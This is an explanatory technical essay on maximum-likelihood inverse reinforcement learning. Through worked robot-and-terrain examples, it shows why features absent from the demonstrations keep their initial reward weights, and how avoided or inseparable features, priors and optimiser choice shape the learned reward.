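# Why maximum-likelihood inverse reinforcement learning gives unseen features an arbitrary reward

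## How a reward is learned from feature counts

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers a reward function from a demonstrator's behaviour, whereas in ordinary reinforcement learning a programmer writes the reward function and an algorithm finds the behaviour. A reward function assigns a number to each situation, and an agent that plans with it looks for behaviour that earns a high total. Most IRL methods describe a situation by a list of measured properties, called features, and learn a reward weight for each. They usually choose the weights that make the demonstrations most probable, a criterion called maximum likelihood. Every feature on the list gets a weight, even if it never appeared in the demonstrator's surroundings, and an agent that meets such a feature later will act on that weight.

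*Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) gives highway driving as an example of a task whose reward is hard to write down. A driver trades off following distance, speed, closeness to the curb, distance from pedestrians and perhaps a slight preference for the middle lane. Abbeel and Ng could both drive, but neither felt able to set these weights confidently. In practice, engineers adjust such weights by hand until the behaviour looks right, and demonstrating the task is much easier. A learned reward may also transfer to new situations. A recorded path is useless once the traffic changes, whereas a reward can guide planning on a road that nobody demonstrated. Abbeel and Ng wrote that the field of reinforcement learning presupposes that the reward is "the most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task".

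### A decision process without a reward

The standard setting is a Markov decision process, which consists of states, actions, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, a distribution over starting states, a discount factor γ that shrinks later rewards, and a reward function. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. An IRL problem replaces the reward function with demonstrations. A policy gives the probability of each action in each state. A trajectory ξ is the sequence of states an agent passes through.

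Take a small wheeled robot that carries tools from a gate to a shed. The yard is a grid of cells. A state is the cell under the robot, an action is a move to a neighbouring cell, and every move succeeds. The programmer gives the robot three features, φ(s) = (asphalt, grass, mud), each equal to 1 if the cell has that surface and 0 if not. The yard contains no mud; the feature is on the list because the robot may work elsewhere later. The reward is linear in the features:

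R(s) = w·φ(s) = w(asphalt)·φ(asphalt) + w(grass)·φ(grass) + w(mud)·φ(mud)

The feature count of a trajectory, φ(ξ), is the sum of the features along it, and without discounting the trajectory's reward is w·φ(ξ). Two trajectories with the same counts earn the same reward, regardless of the order in which they visit the cells. Suppose the yard has four routes from gate to shed, ignoring loops and detours, and a person drives the robot from gate to shed 25 times.

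| Route | Asphalt cells | Grass cells | Demonstrated drives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Road all the way round | 6 | 0 | 10 |
| Northern shortcut | 3 | 1 | 14 |
| Southern shortcut | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Straight over the lawn | 0 | 3 | 1 |

The demonstrated count c is the average over the 25 drives: 4.08 cells of asphalt, 0.68 of grass and none of mud. The methods below learn about the weights only through c.

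### Many rewards fit the same behaviour

In *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) named the central difficulty degeneracy: a large set of reward functions makes the observed policy optimal. They characterised the set exactly. Call the demonstrator's action in each state action 1, let P₁ be the matrix of transition probabilities under those actions, and let Pₐ be the matrix for some alternative action a. As a 2018 explainer, The Gradient's *Learning from humans*, sets out, the demonstrator's policy is optimal for a reward vector R if and only if, for every alternative a and in every component,

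(P₁ − Pₐ)(I − γP₁)⁻¹R ≥ 0

The factor (I − γP₁)⁻¹R is the long-run value of each state under the demonstrator's policy, so the condition requires that no one-step deviation leads, on average, to more valuable states. A reward of 0 in every state satisfies this for any policy, as does a reward of 5 in every state, because all states then have the same value. Ng and Russell chose among the candidates using heuristics that favoured a wide gap between the demonstrated action and the next best one and penalised large rewards.

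Silly rewards are a smaller problem than rewards that fit the same drives but lead to different routes elsewhere. Suppose the person had taken the road on all 25 drives. Weights of −1 for asphalt and −4 for grass make the road the best of the four routes, and so do −1 and −400. In another yard, where crossing one cell of grass would save ten cells of asphalt, the robot would cross the grass under the first reward and stay on the road under the second. In *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Gleave and Toyer (2022) make the same distinction between differences in reward that never change the best policy, such as overall scale, and differences that do, though perhaps only in states that no demonstration reached.

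Abbeel and Ng set out to match the demonstrator's feature counts instead of recovering the true reward. With a linear reward, the expected total reward of any policy equals the weights w times its expected feature counts (discounted, in their version). A policy with the same expected counts as the demonstrator therefore earns the same expected reward, whatever the true weights are. A later section examines the limits of this guarantee. Their algorithm starts from an arbitrary policy. In each round, it finds the weights, of bounded size, under which the demonstrator beats every policy found so far by the widest margin. It then computes the best policy for those weights and adds it to the collection, repeating until the margin is small. A mixture of the collected policies then comes close to the demonstrated counts.

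In a highway simulation, Abbeel and Ng's algorithm reproduced five driving styles, judged by eye, from two minutes of demonstration each. The learned weights mostly made intuitive sense. In the reported runs, a collision had a weight of −0.08 after careful driving and +0.23 after deliberate ramming. Abbeel and Ng added that their theory guarantees nothing about the weights themselves, which their method uses only to produce a policy.

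### The maximum entropy model

Many distributions over trajectories can have the same expected feature counts. In the yard, any distribution that matches c must give the road a probability of 0.40, the lawn 0.04 and the two shortcuts a combined 0.56, but it can divide the 0.56 between them in any way. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008) uses a principle from statistics to choose the matching distribution with the highest entropy, −Σ P(ξ) ln P(ξ), which measures how evenly a distribution spreads its probability. It favors some trajectories over others only as far as the counts require. Each shortcut therefore gets 0.28, even though the person always took the northern one, because no feature on the list distinguishes them.

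For an environment without chance, the maximum entropy distribution has a simple form:

P(ξ | w) = exp(w·φ(ξ)) / Z(w), where Z(w) = Σ exp(w·φ(ξ)) over all possible trajectories

Trajectories with equal reward are equally probable, and each extra unit of reward multiplies the probability by e, about 2.7. A route with low reward is less probable but still possible, so the model can account for the one drive over the lawn as a mistake.

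The average log-likelihood of m demonstrations, and its gradient, take three lines:

L(w) = (1/m) Σ ln P(ξᵢ | w) = w·c − ln Z(w)

∇ ln Z(w) = (1/Z(w)) Σ φ(ξ) exp(w·φ(ξ)) = Σ P(ξ | w) φ(ξ) = E[φ(ξ) | w]

∇L(w) = c − E[φ(ξ) | w]

The first term, the demonstrated feature count, comes from the data and stays fixed throughout training. The second, the expected feature count, is the amount of each feature in the trajectories predicted by the current weights in the training environment. It changes whenever the weights change, and computing it requires a model of that environment. Gradient ascent repeats the step w ← w + α(c − E[φ(ξ) | w]) with a small step size α. Each step raises a feature's weight if the demonstrations contain more of that feature than the current weights predict, and lowers it if they contain less. At a maximum, the two counts are equal. Because the log-likelihood is concave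 in w, gradient ascent cannot get stuck at a lower local maximum.

In the yard, with all weights at zero, each route has a probability of one quarter, and the expected counts are 3 cells of asphalt and 1.25 of grass. The gradient is +1.08 for asphalt and −0.57 for grass, so the first step gives asphalt a positive weight. As the grass weight falls, the model predicts too many drives round the road, the expected asphalt count rises above the demonstrated count of 4.08, and the asphalt weight comes back down. The weights settle at about −0.41 for asphalt and −1.59 for grass, the only pair that gives the four routes probabilities of 0.40, 0.28, 0.28 and 0.04. Both weights are negative, and the penalty for grass is almost four times that for asphalt, which can't be read off the raw counts.

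The all-zero reward also no longer fits the 25 drives, because it now predicts that all four routes are equally common. *Reward Identification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* states more generally that a constant reward can rationalise any optimal behaviour in the classical setting, but not in the maximum entropy framework.

### Why likelihood and matching are one problem

That the likelihood gradient vanishes when the counts match is no coincidence. Start from the other end, with the task of maximising the entropy H(P) subject to the constraint that the expected counts equal c. The standard technique attaches a multiplier to each constraint, one per feature, and collects the multipliers in a vector w:

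H(P) + w·(Σ P(ξ)φ(ξ) − c)

For a fixed w, the distribution that maximises this expression is exp(w·φ(ξ))/Z(w), which is the model above, and the maximum is ln Z(w) − w·c. The remaining step is to choose the multipliers w that minimise this maximum. Because this maximum equals −L(w), minimising it is the same calculation as maximising the likelihood, with the sign of the gradient reversed.

*An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (Osa, Pajarinen and colleagues, 2018) describes the reward weights as Lagrange multipliers for the matching constraint. Each multiplier takes whatever value makes the predicted count of one feature match the demonstrated count in one environment. The mathematics of matching doesn't show that the weight on grass measures how much the demonstrator likes grass.

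### From the yard to real roads

The number of trajectories grows exponentially with their length, so listing them all is practical with four routes but not in a city. Ziebart and colleagues instead compute the expected feature counts with two sweeps over the states. A backward sweep from the destination computes, for each state, the sum of the exponentiated rewards of all paths from that state to the destination. The ratios of these sums give the probability of each action. A forward sweep from the start then uses these probabilities to compute the expected number of visits to each state. Multiplying each state's expected visits by its features and summing over all states gives E[φ(ξ) | w].

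The method was tested on GPS traces from 25 Yellow Cab drivers in Pittsburgh, covering more than 100,000 miles on a network of over 300,000 road segments. Twenty-two counts described each route: miles by road type, speed and number of lanes, and the number of each kind of turn. On 7,403 withheld trips, the model's most likely route shared 78.8% of its distance with the route the driver took, compared with 72.4% for a simple fastest-route prediction and 75.3% for another IRL method. The gain over the other IRL method is modest but statistically significant. The withheld trips used the same road network as the training trips, so the results don't show how well the model transfers to new networks.

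In a stochastic environment, multiplying the exponentiated reward by the transition probabilities makes the model risk-seeking, Gleave and Toyer show, because a trajectory that depends on luck can still be rated likely if its reward is high enough. Maximum causal entropy IRL, a later version, corrects this by letting each action depend only on the information the agent has at the time. The gradient is still the demonstrated feature counts minus the expected counts, and the method reduces to the model above when the environment is deterministic and the starting state is fixed. A neural network can also replace the linear reward. The maximum entropy justification then no longer applies, but Gleave and Toyer report that the method still seems to work well in practice.

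A second maximum-likelihood form, used by Monica Babes-Vroman and colleagues among others, assigns probabilities to single actions instead of whole trajectories. An action's probability grows exponentially with its long-run value, which is the reward that follows if the agent acts optimally afterwards. The two forms can give different probabilities even on simple maps. Ziebart and colleagues gave an example with three equally good paths, two of which share their first stretch. The trajectory model gives each path a probability of one third, while the action model gives the separate path one half and the other two one quarter each.

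Robotics and driving both use learned rewards. Osa and colleagues describe a four-legged robot that plans its footsteps with a cost function recovered from expert demonstrations, so that the planning strategy can carry over to different terrain. Gleave and Toyer note that vehicle manufacturers can cheaply collect demonstrations from their customers' everyday driving. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026), a textbook that grew out of a Stanford course, has a separate section on IRL alongside its coverage of directly copying a demonstrator's actions.

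## Why an absent feature keeps its initial weight

In the yard, the weights for asphalt and grass settled at −0.41 and −1.59. The mud weight never moved. Whatever number the programmer gave it before training was still there at the end, and the proof takes only a few lines. The gradient has one component per feature, and the component for mud is

∂L/∂w(mud) = c(mud) − E[φ(mud) | w]

The yard has no mud, so φ(mud) is 0 for every trajectory the robot could take there. The first term of the gradient's mud component is an average of zeros. The second is a sum of zeros weighted by trajectory probabilities, so it is zero whatever those probabilities are. The component is therefore zero at every w, and gradient ascent never changes the mud weight, however much the other weights change.

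More demonstrations in the same yard would not help, because the mud weight always multiplies a zero in the trajectory reward w·φ(ξ). It therefore drops out of both exp(w·φ(ξ)) and Z(w), and the likelihood is the same whether the mud weight is 0, −1 or 1,000. This does not depend on the maximum entropy form. The mud weight also drops out of the causal and action-by-action versions, because they too compute their probabilities from rewards that the agent can reach in the training environment.

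Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, proved a similar result for rewards without features, where each transition from one state to another has its own reward value. Even with unlimited trajectories from a demonstrator who makes random mistakes and so eventually tries every reachable transition, the reward of an unreachable transition can take any value without changing the data.

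### A zero count in the demonstrations is not enough

A feature with a zero count in the demonstrations keeps its initial weight only if the model's expected count for it is also zero. Ellis, Wigness and colleagues (2021), in *Risk Averse Bayesian Reward Learning for Autonomous Navigation from Human Demonstration*, give the usual short explanation, that a maximum-likelihood method leaves the weight for water at its initial value "because its feature count is zero". Their conclusion is right because no state in their training environment contains water (their simulated robot later drove through mud for the same reason). But suppose the person in the yard had taken the road on all 25 drives. The demonstrated count for grass would be zero, yet with all weights at zero the model expects 1.25 cells of grass per drive. The gradient for grass would be −1.25, so its weight would fall. Grass would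 then be an avoided feature, one that the demonstrator could have used and did not.

A feature can keep its initial weight even if it appears in every demonstration. Suppose every route out of the gate starts on the same concrete slab, and each trajectory contains exactly one cell of concrete. The demonstrated count is 1 and the expected count is 1 under any weights, so the gradient for the concrete weight is always zero and the weight never moves. A single feature's weight can move only if the feature's count differs between trajectories, because only then can the model's expected count be wrong.

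"Possible" here means possible under the training procedure, which may consider fewer paths than the map allows. In their taxi study, Ziebart and colleagues maximised the probability of each demonstrated path within a fixed class of reasonably good paths, which made the computation faster and limited cycles. A kind of road that appeared on no path in that class would have had an expected count of zero, even if it were common in Pittsburgh. *TravSUITE* (2026), a system for off-road driving, narrows the set further by replacing the expectation with a single trajectory. It plans the best route under the current costs, then computes the gradient for the cost map by comparing the cells on that route with the cells the expert visited. A cell on neither route gets no gradient of its own.

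### Two routes and a patch of mud

A smaller example shows how much can depend on the untouched number. The training map offers route A, with three cells of asphalt, and route B, with two cells of grass. A person takes A nine times out of ten. Mud is on the feature list but not on the map. Writing p for the probability that the model gives to A, the demonstrated counts are (2.7, 0.2, 0), the expected counts are (3p, 2 − 2p, 0), and the gradient is

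∇L(w) = (0.9 − p)·(3, −2, 0)

Training stops when p reaches 0.9, which makes the odds of A against B nine to one:

3·w(asphalt) − 2·w(grass) = ln 9 ≈ 2.197

The ten demonstrations constrain the three weights only through that single equation. If the weights start at zero, every step moves them along the direction (3, −2, 0). Only one point on that line satisfies the equation, with weights of 0.507 for asphalt, −0.338 for grass and 0 for mud.

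The robot then moves to a test map with two routes of equal length, one over three cells of grass and one through three cells of mud. The grass route has a reward of −1.01 and the mud route has a reward of 0, so the model gives the mud route a probability of 0.73. A different initial weight for mud would change this probability.

| Initial mud weight | Average log-likelihood in training | Probability of the mud route in the test |
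|---|---|---|
| +1 | −0.325 | 0.98 |
| 0 | −0.325 | 0.73 |
| −0.338 | −0.325 | 0.50 |
| −1 | −0.325 | 0.12 |

The four models fit the demonstrations equally well, and no test on the training map could distinguish them, with or without withheld drives. Their behavior differs even more when the planner always picks the route with the highest reward. That planner drives into the mud for any initial weight above −0.338 and stays on the grass for any weight below it.

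### Which part of the weights the data determine

The gradient in this example always points along (3, −2, 0), the difference between the feature counts of the two routes. In general, the gradient lies in D, the span of all the differences φ(ξ) − φ(ξ′) between possible training trajectories. D contains every vector you get by scaling and adding these differences. Any weight vector splits into a part inside D and a part at right angles to D, which lies in the null space of these differences.

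The likelihood depends only on the part of w inside D. If v is at right angles to every difference, then v·φ(ξ) has the same value k for all trajectories. Adding v to w multiplies both Z(w) and every exp(w·φ(ξ)) by eᵏ, so the two factors cancel.

Gradient ascent, moreover, changes only that part. Write q(ξ) for the share of demonstrations that follow ξ. Since q and P both sum to one, the gradient is a weighted sum of differences:

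c − E[φ(ξ) | w] = Σ Σ q(ξ)·P(ξ′ | w)·(φ(ξ) − φ(ξ′))

Every step therefore lies in D, so the component of w orthogonal to D keeps its initial value. In the yard, the differences (3, −1, 0) and (6, −3, 0) between routes span all combinations of asphalt and grass, so only the mud weight never changes.

The curvature of the likelihood gives the same answer. The matrix of second derivatives is minus the covariance of the feature counts under the model. At the maximum of the two-route example, the covariance matrix is

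| | Asphalt | Grass | Mud |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asphalt | 0.81 | −0.54 | 0 |
| Grass | −0.54 | 0.36 | 0 |
| Mud | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The mud row is all zeros, so the likelihood is flat in the mud weight. The other two rows are multiples of each other, so (2, 3, 0) is a second flat direction. Moving the weights in that direction adds the same amount to both routes' rewards, so the data don't determine the asphalt and grass weights separately either.

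Statisticians have long known that a likelihood can be flat, meaning constant, along some directions. The maximum entropy model belongs to the exponential family, a large class of distributions that also includes logistic regression. For this class, Geyer (2009), in *Likelihood Inference in Exponential Families and Directions of Recession*, proved that the likelihood is flat along a direction exactly when that direction is perpendicular to every difference between the possible data and the observed data. Any two maximum-likelihood estimates differ by such a direction and imply the same probability distribution. Geyer concluded that the lack of a unique estimate is "merely a computational nuisance". That is fair if one needs only the distribution, but an IRL user wants to carry the weights to another map, where the set of possible trajectories is different and the direction is no longer flat.

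Geyer notes that when a coefficient is not estimable, R's standard regression function drops it and prints "NA". A typical IRL program instead prints the initial value, in the same column and to the same number of decimals as the learned weights.

The maximum entropy framework gives a unique distribution over trajectories, but the weights are unique only if D fills the whole space of weights, and one absent feature is enough to prevent that. Snoswell, Singh and Ye (2020) write in *Revisiting Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that the framework leads to a "unique reward parameter solution" and so resolves the ambiguity of IRL, which is not true when a feature is absent.

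The span also shows whether the demonstrations settle a particular decision. The model's preference between two new routes depends on w·(φ(ξ) − φ(ξ′)), and the demonstrations determine this number if and only if the difference in counts lies in D. For six cells of asphalt against four of grass, the difference is (6, −4, 0). This is twice the training difference, so every maximum-likelihood solution gives odds of 81 to 1 for the asphalt, even though nobody demonstrated either route. For three cells of grass against three of mud, the difference is (0, 3, −3), which is outside D, so the odds depend partly on the initial weight. Anyone with the training map and the feature list can run this check before the robot moves.

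*Characterizing Identifiability and Generalization for Inverse Receding-Horizon Linear-Quadratic Regulator Problems* (2026) has a parallel result for a classic control engineering problem, recovering a controller's quadratic cost function from its actions. Every cost function consistent with the observations exactly predicts the expert's next action at any state in the affine hull of the observed states, which is the set of their weighted combinations with weights that sum to one. Outside the hull, the paper bounds the error instead, except in the easier case where only the linear part of the cost is unknown.

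Features make even this much transfer possible. With a separate reward for every transition, Skalse and colleagues find no guarantee when two environments have very different reachable states, because the learned reward then depends mostly on the algorithm's inductive bias (its built-in tendency to prefer some solutions over others). If the reward can depend on where a transition ends, much smaller changes to the environment also remove the guarantee. Suppose an action leads to one of two places with equal probability. Training determines only the average of the two rewards, so 0 and 0 fit as well as +10 and −10. In a new environment where the first place has a 90% chance, the first pair still averages 0, but the second averages +8.

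### Weight decay and priors

Programmers often add a penalty on large weights, known as weight decay. It amounts to a Gaussian prior, a bell-shaped belief about the weights before any data arrive, and training then maximises

L(w) − (λ/2)·|w − μ|²

where μ is the centre of the prior, usually zero, and λ is the strength of the penalty. The mud weight now does move. Its gradient is −λ(w(mud) − μ(mud)), so each step closes a fraction αλ of the gap between the weight and the prior's centre. With αλ = 0.001 and a centre at zero, a mud weight that starts at −1 reaches −0.37 after 1,000 steps and −0.007 after 5,000. Stopping early leaves a blend of the initial weight and the centre. Training to the end leaves the centre. No demonstration enters the calculation at any point, so the final number is just as much the programmer's choice as before, though it no longer depends on where the optimiser started.

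Zero is not a neutral weight for an absent feature, because its effect depends on the signs of the other features' learned weights. In the yard, both learned weights are negative, so a mud weight of zero makes mud the best surface on the list, better than the asphalt that the person mostly drove on. Given a choice between three cells of mud and three of asphalt, the model would take the mud with probability 0.77. If the learned weights had been positive, the same zero would have made mud the worst surface.

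Penalising the absolute size of the weights instead of their square has a similar effect, and drives the mud weight to exactly zero. Ziebart and colleagues fitted their taxi model with exponentiated gradient descent and noted that it acts on the weights roughly like this penalty.

A prior can also tie features together. If the programmer believes that mud and grass are alike, and sets a correlation of 0.5 between their weights (with equal variances and centres at zero), the fitted mud weight is half the fitted grass weight. The demonstrations now influence the mud weight, but only through an assumed resemblance that they can't test. This may well be an improvement, since people do know things about mud, but it depends on someone supplying that knowledge. There is also no standard prior to fall back on. *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*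 (2025), which looks for behaviour that does well on average over the rewards compatible with the demonstrations, shows that the most popular prior over rewards in the literature is biased.

### Momentum and adaptive step sizes

Few people train with plain gradient ascent, but without a penalty, the following methods also leave the mud weight exactly where it started. Momentum methods add a fraction of the previous step to the current one, but for mud all the previous steps were zero. Gradients computed from a random subset of the demonstrations also have no mud component. L-BFGS-B, the method that Snoswell and colleagues used, estimates curvature from past gradients and steps, which have no mud component either. The adaptive methods Adam and AdaGrad divide each weight's gradient by a running measure of its past size, plus a small constant to avoid dividing by zero. For mud, this is zero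 divided by the small constant, which is zero.

The choice of optimiser can still change what the robot does about mud, because it changes the weights on the other features. In *Characterizing Implicit Bias in Terms of Optimization Geometry*, Gunasekar, Lee and colleagues (2018) studied linear regression with more weights than data points, where many solutions fit perfectly. Gradient descent ends at the solution closest to its starting point, because the gradients always lie in the span of the data. The same is true in the two-route example, where (0.507, −0.338, 0) is the weight vector closest to zero that satisfies the equation.

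Adaptive methods break this pattern. In the two-route example, the asphalt gradient is always −1.5 times the grass gradient, and dividing each by its own past size removes the factor of 1.5. Adam and AdaGrad therefore move the two weights by equal amounts in opposite directions, to 0.439 and −0.439. The fit to the demonstrations is unchanged and the mud weight is still 0, but the probability of driving into the mud rises from 0.73 to 0.79. *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (2017) similarly found that Adam qualitatively changed the solution in classification problems, while momentum did not.

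With weight decay, the weight on mud depends on how the optimiser applies the decay. If the penalty is part of the gradient, it is mud's only gradient, and Adam's division cancels its strength λ. Even a very weak penalty then pulls the weight towards zero at nearly full speed. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on deep learning theory, explains that AdamW, a widely used variant, applies the decay separately from the rescaled gradient. With a step size of 0.001 and a decay of 0.01, a mud weight of −1 is close to zero after 3,000 steps of Adam but still at −0.97 after 3,000 steps of AdamW. On the test map, the robot trained with Adam would probably take the mud and the one trained with AdamW would probably avoid it, though few users would expect this setting to affect how a robot treats mud.

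### Neural-network rewards

The proof relies on mud having its own weight. *Maximum Entropy Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2015) replaced the weighted sum of hand-picked features with a neural network. The conclusion changes for such a network because all inputs share most of the parameters.

The simplest case of sharing is a constant b added to the reward of every cell. In the two-route example, the demonstrations favour route A, which has three cells while route B has two, so training raises b. Starting from zero, gradient ascent now finishes at 0.471 for asphalt, −0.314 for grass, 0 for mud and 0.157 for b. The reward of a mud cell has risen from 0 to 0.157 without any evidence about mud, because the person happened to prefer a route with more cells.

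For a general network with parameters θ, Gleave and Toyer derive a gradient of the familiar form, with the slope ∇r(s), the derivative of the reward at s with respect to θ, in place of the features. Without discounting, one small step changes the reward at a new input x by approximately

α · Σ d(s)·(∇r(s)·∇r(x))

where the sum runs over the training states and d(s) is the demonstrated number of visits to s minus the expected number. With one weight per terrain, the product ∇r(s)·∇r(x) is zero whenever s is grass or asphalt and x is mud, which gives back the original proof. In a network it is rarely zero. The reward of mud drifts during training by an amount that depends on how similarly the network treats mud and the terrains it was trained on. It is an extrapolation, and "it keeps its initial value" is no longer accurate.

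Part of the initial value does survive inside the network. If one input indicates mud, it is zero throughout training, so the parameters connecting it to the first layer have a zero gradient and keep their random starting values. When the robot encounters mud, the input becomes nonzero and passes through these untrained parameters into layers that were trained on other features. A network that uses camera images has no separate input for mud, so its reward for mud depends on how mud looks in the images. If wet mud resembles asphalt, the network may well give it a similar reward.

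*Wide Neural Networks of Any Depth Evolve as Linear Models* (Lee, Xiao et al., 2019) showed that in the limit of infinite width, a network trains like a linear model built around its initial parameters, and found close agreement at practical sizes. If such a network is trained on squared error, its final output at a new input is its initial output plus a correction from the training inputs, in which similar inputs count for more. *Contextual Similarity Distillation* (2025) writes this as an affine transformation of the initial function. IRL does not train on squared error, so the formula is only a guide. It suggests that an input with almost nothing in common with the training data will keep roughly the reward that the random initial network gave it, and that retraining the network from a different random start can give a different reward for mud.

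## How avoided and inseparable features differ from absent ones

In the two-route example, one drive in ten crossed the grass, and that drive is the reason the grass weight settled at a finite value. Suppose the person takes route A, the three cells of asphalt, on all ten drives. Grass is then an avoided feature, available but never used. The demonstrated counts are (3, 0, 0), the expected counts are (3p, 2 − 2p, 0) as before, and the gradient is

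∇L(w) = (1 − p)·(3, −2, 0)

Route B always has a probability above zero under the model, so p stays below 1 and the gradient is never zero. Each step raises the asphalt weight and lowers the grass weight. The average log-likelihood, ln p, rises towards zero without reaching it, so no finite set of weights maximises it.

The robot's final grass weight therefore depends on what stops the training. With a penalty of (λ/2)·|w|², training converges where the gradient of the penalty balances the gradient of the likelihood. Without a penalty, the weights grow in magnitude with the logarithm of the number of steps, and training ten times as long lowers the grass weight by about another 0.35. In the table below, all weights start at zero, and the step size without a penalty is 0.1. The last column refers to the earlier test map, which has three cells of grass on one route and three of mud on the other.

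| What stops the training | Grass weight | Probability of A in training | Probability of the mud route in the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty, λ = 0.1 | −0.55 | 0.973 | 0.84 |
| Penalty, λ = 0.01 | −0.84 | 0.996 | 0.93 |
| 1,000 steps, no penalty | −1.10 | 0.999 | 0.96 |
| 100,000 steps, no penalty | −1.81 | above 0.999 | above 0.99 |

The four robots behave almost identically on the training map. They differ when crossing grass has to be weighed against a fixed penalty. If a programmer adds a hand-set penalty of 1 for a late delivery, and crossing one extra cell of grass would prevent the delay, the first two robots cross it and the other two arrive late. The last column shows a side effect on mud, whose weight is 0 in every row. As training lowers the weight of grass, the reward for mud rises relative to the reward for grass.

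Even the sign of the grass weight depends partly on the starting weights. Ten drives on A show only that three cells of asphalt are better than two of grass, which compares the two weights without determining the sign of either. If the weights start at 2 for asphalt and 3 for grass, the two routes are worth the same, as they are when both weights are zero. Training then lowers the grass weight as slowly as before, and at this step size the weight would take more than 200 million steps to become negative.

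### Directions of constancy and recession

Geyer calls the flat directions described earlier, such as a change to the mud weight alone, directions of constancy, and calls changes to the weights along which the likelihood never falls directions of recession. Directions of recession include the directions of constancy, but along any other direction of recession the likelihood rises for ever. Geyer proved that a finite maximum exists exactly when every direction of recession is also a direction of constancy.

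In IRL, δ is a direction of recession if δ·φ(ξ) ≤ δ·c for every possible trajectory ξ. Since c is the average feature count of the demonstrations, this can hold only if every demonstration is optimal under the reward with weights δ. If such a reward exists and at least one possible trajectory is worse under it, the maximum-likelihood weights diverge to infinity. The weights can be finite only if at least one demonstration is suboptimal under every reward the features can express, apart from rewards that score all trajectories alike.

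This can also happen when no feature is avoided. If the one drive over the lawn is removed from the yard example in the first section, ten drives on the road and fourteen on the northern shortcut remain, so asphalt and grass both still appear in the demonstrations. But weights of −1 for asphalt and −3 for grass give the road and each shortcut a total reward of −6, and the lawn −9. All 24 drives are therefore optimal, and training pushes both weights down without limit in the ratio of one to three. Only the drive over the lawn had kept them at −0.41 and −1.59.

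Geyer showed that along such a direction the model approaches a definite limit, which is the original model restricted to the outcomes that score highest. In the yard, the limit gives the road a probability of 0.42, each shortcut 0.29 and the lawn 0. It also makes the reward for one cell of grass equal to the total for three cells of asphalt, because the person used both the road and the shortcut. If the person had taken the road on every drive, and asphalt had a negative reward, the data would show only that one cell of grass has a lower reward than three cells of asphalt together. That is why −4 and −400 fitted equally well in the first section.

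With only two routes, the maximum entropy model is a logistic regression in which the log-odds of A are w·(φ(A) − φ(B)). Statisticians call the ten-out-of-ten case separation, meaning that some combination of the predictors splits the outcomes perfectly. *An investigation of penalization and data augmentation to improve convergence*, a paper on medical statistics, cites a proof by Albert and Anderson that finite maximum-likelihood estimates exist if and only if the data are not separable. According to *No rationale for 1 variable per 10 events criterion*, estimates from separated data can vary considerably between software packages because they use different rules for when to stop. The last two rows of the table above show the same effect in IRL. Software doesn't always warn users about the problem. In one of Geyer's examples, R fits a model with 64 parameters without a warning, although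 the correct estimate is at infinity.

The ten drives do support a lower bound. Geyer's method finds the weakest preference for A under which the observed data would still have a 5% chance. Choosing A in all ten drives has that chance when p is 0.74, so a 95% confidence interval for the log-odds of A runs from 1.05 to infinity. With a hundred out of a hundred, the interval starts at 3.49. More demonstrations in the same place therefore give more information about an avoided feature, but none about an absent one.

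Firth's logistic regression, a standard repair for separation, keeps the estimates finite by multiplying the likelihood by the square root of the determinant of the Fisher information matrix. Applied to the log-odds of A, it amounts to adding half a drive to each route, which gives odds of 21 to 1. It can't be applied directly to the three weights, because their Fisher information matrix is proportional to the covariance matrix of the feature counts. An absent feature, here mud, gives that matrix a row of zeros and so a determinant of zero, which makes the method unusable even for the avoided features.

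### Two sensors that agree in training

Now suppose the robot has no grass feature. It has a camera that reports whether a cell is green and a probe that reports whether it is soft. Every grass cell on the training map is both, and nothing else there is either. The features are (asphalt, green, soft), route A has counts (3, 0, 0) and route B has (0, 2, 2). With nine drives out of ten on A, the gradient is

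∇L(w) = (0.9 − p)·(3, −2, −2)

The weights on green and soft receive identical updates at every step, so their difference keeps its initial value, for the same reason the mud weight did. Training stops when 3·w(asphalt) − 2·(w(green) + w(soft)) = ln 9, where the two weights appear only as a sum. Replacing the two features with their sum and their difference would not change the model, and "green minus soft" is zero in every cell of the training map. An inseparable pair therefore contains an absent feature, the difference between the two sensors, even though both sensors were active in the demonstrations and training changed both weights.

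If the weights for green and soft both start at zero, they both finish at −0.26. If they start at +1 and −1, they finish at +0.74 and −1.26. Both pairs sum to −0.52, which is the reward of a grass cell because grass is both green and soft. The robot then has to choose between three cells of green-painted decking, which is firm, and three of sand, which is soft but not green. It is equally likely to choose either under the first set of weights, but favours the decking by about 400 to 1 under the second.

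Gradient ascent from zero splits the grass penalty evenly when the two features are on the same scale, so an even split is not a sign of caution. If the probe reports softness on a scale from 0 to 10 and grass scores 10, the same training puts about 99% of the penalty on softness. A penalty on squared weights leads to the same division. R drops a redundant predictor, which Geyer notes is equivalent to giving it a coefficient of zero, so the other carries the whole effect. If the person avoided grass because the wheels sink, only one of these answers is right, and the training map can't show which. Researchers have staged this kind of disagreement between sensors in a simulated world called Lavaland.

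A single map on which some trajectories contain different amounts of green and soft would add the missing direction to D, whereas more drives over the same lawns would not.

### When the expected count leaves out what the demonstrator avoided

Only the expected count pushes down the reward of an avoided feature. Computing that count exactly takes a lot of computation on a large map, so many methods approximate it, as Ziebart and colleagues did for the taxis. The choice of approximation can turn an avoided feature into an absent one.

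In the extreme case, a program estimates the expected counts from the demonstrations themselves. With ten drives on A, the estimate is (3, 0, 0) and the gradient is zero, so the program learns nothing about grass. Sampling trajectories from the current model is safer. Once p reaches 0.999, a batch of 100 samples will usually contain no drive over the grass, but an occasional batch will contain one and produce a large gradient, and on average the gradient is correct. Problems arise when the samples, or the states at which a program evaluates its objective, stay close to the demonstrations by design.

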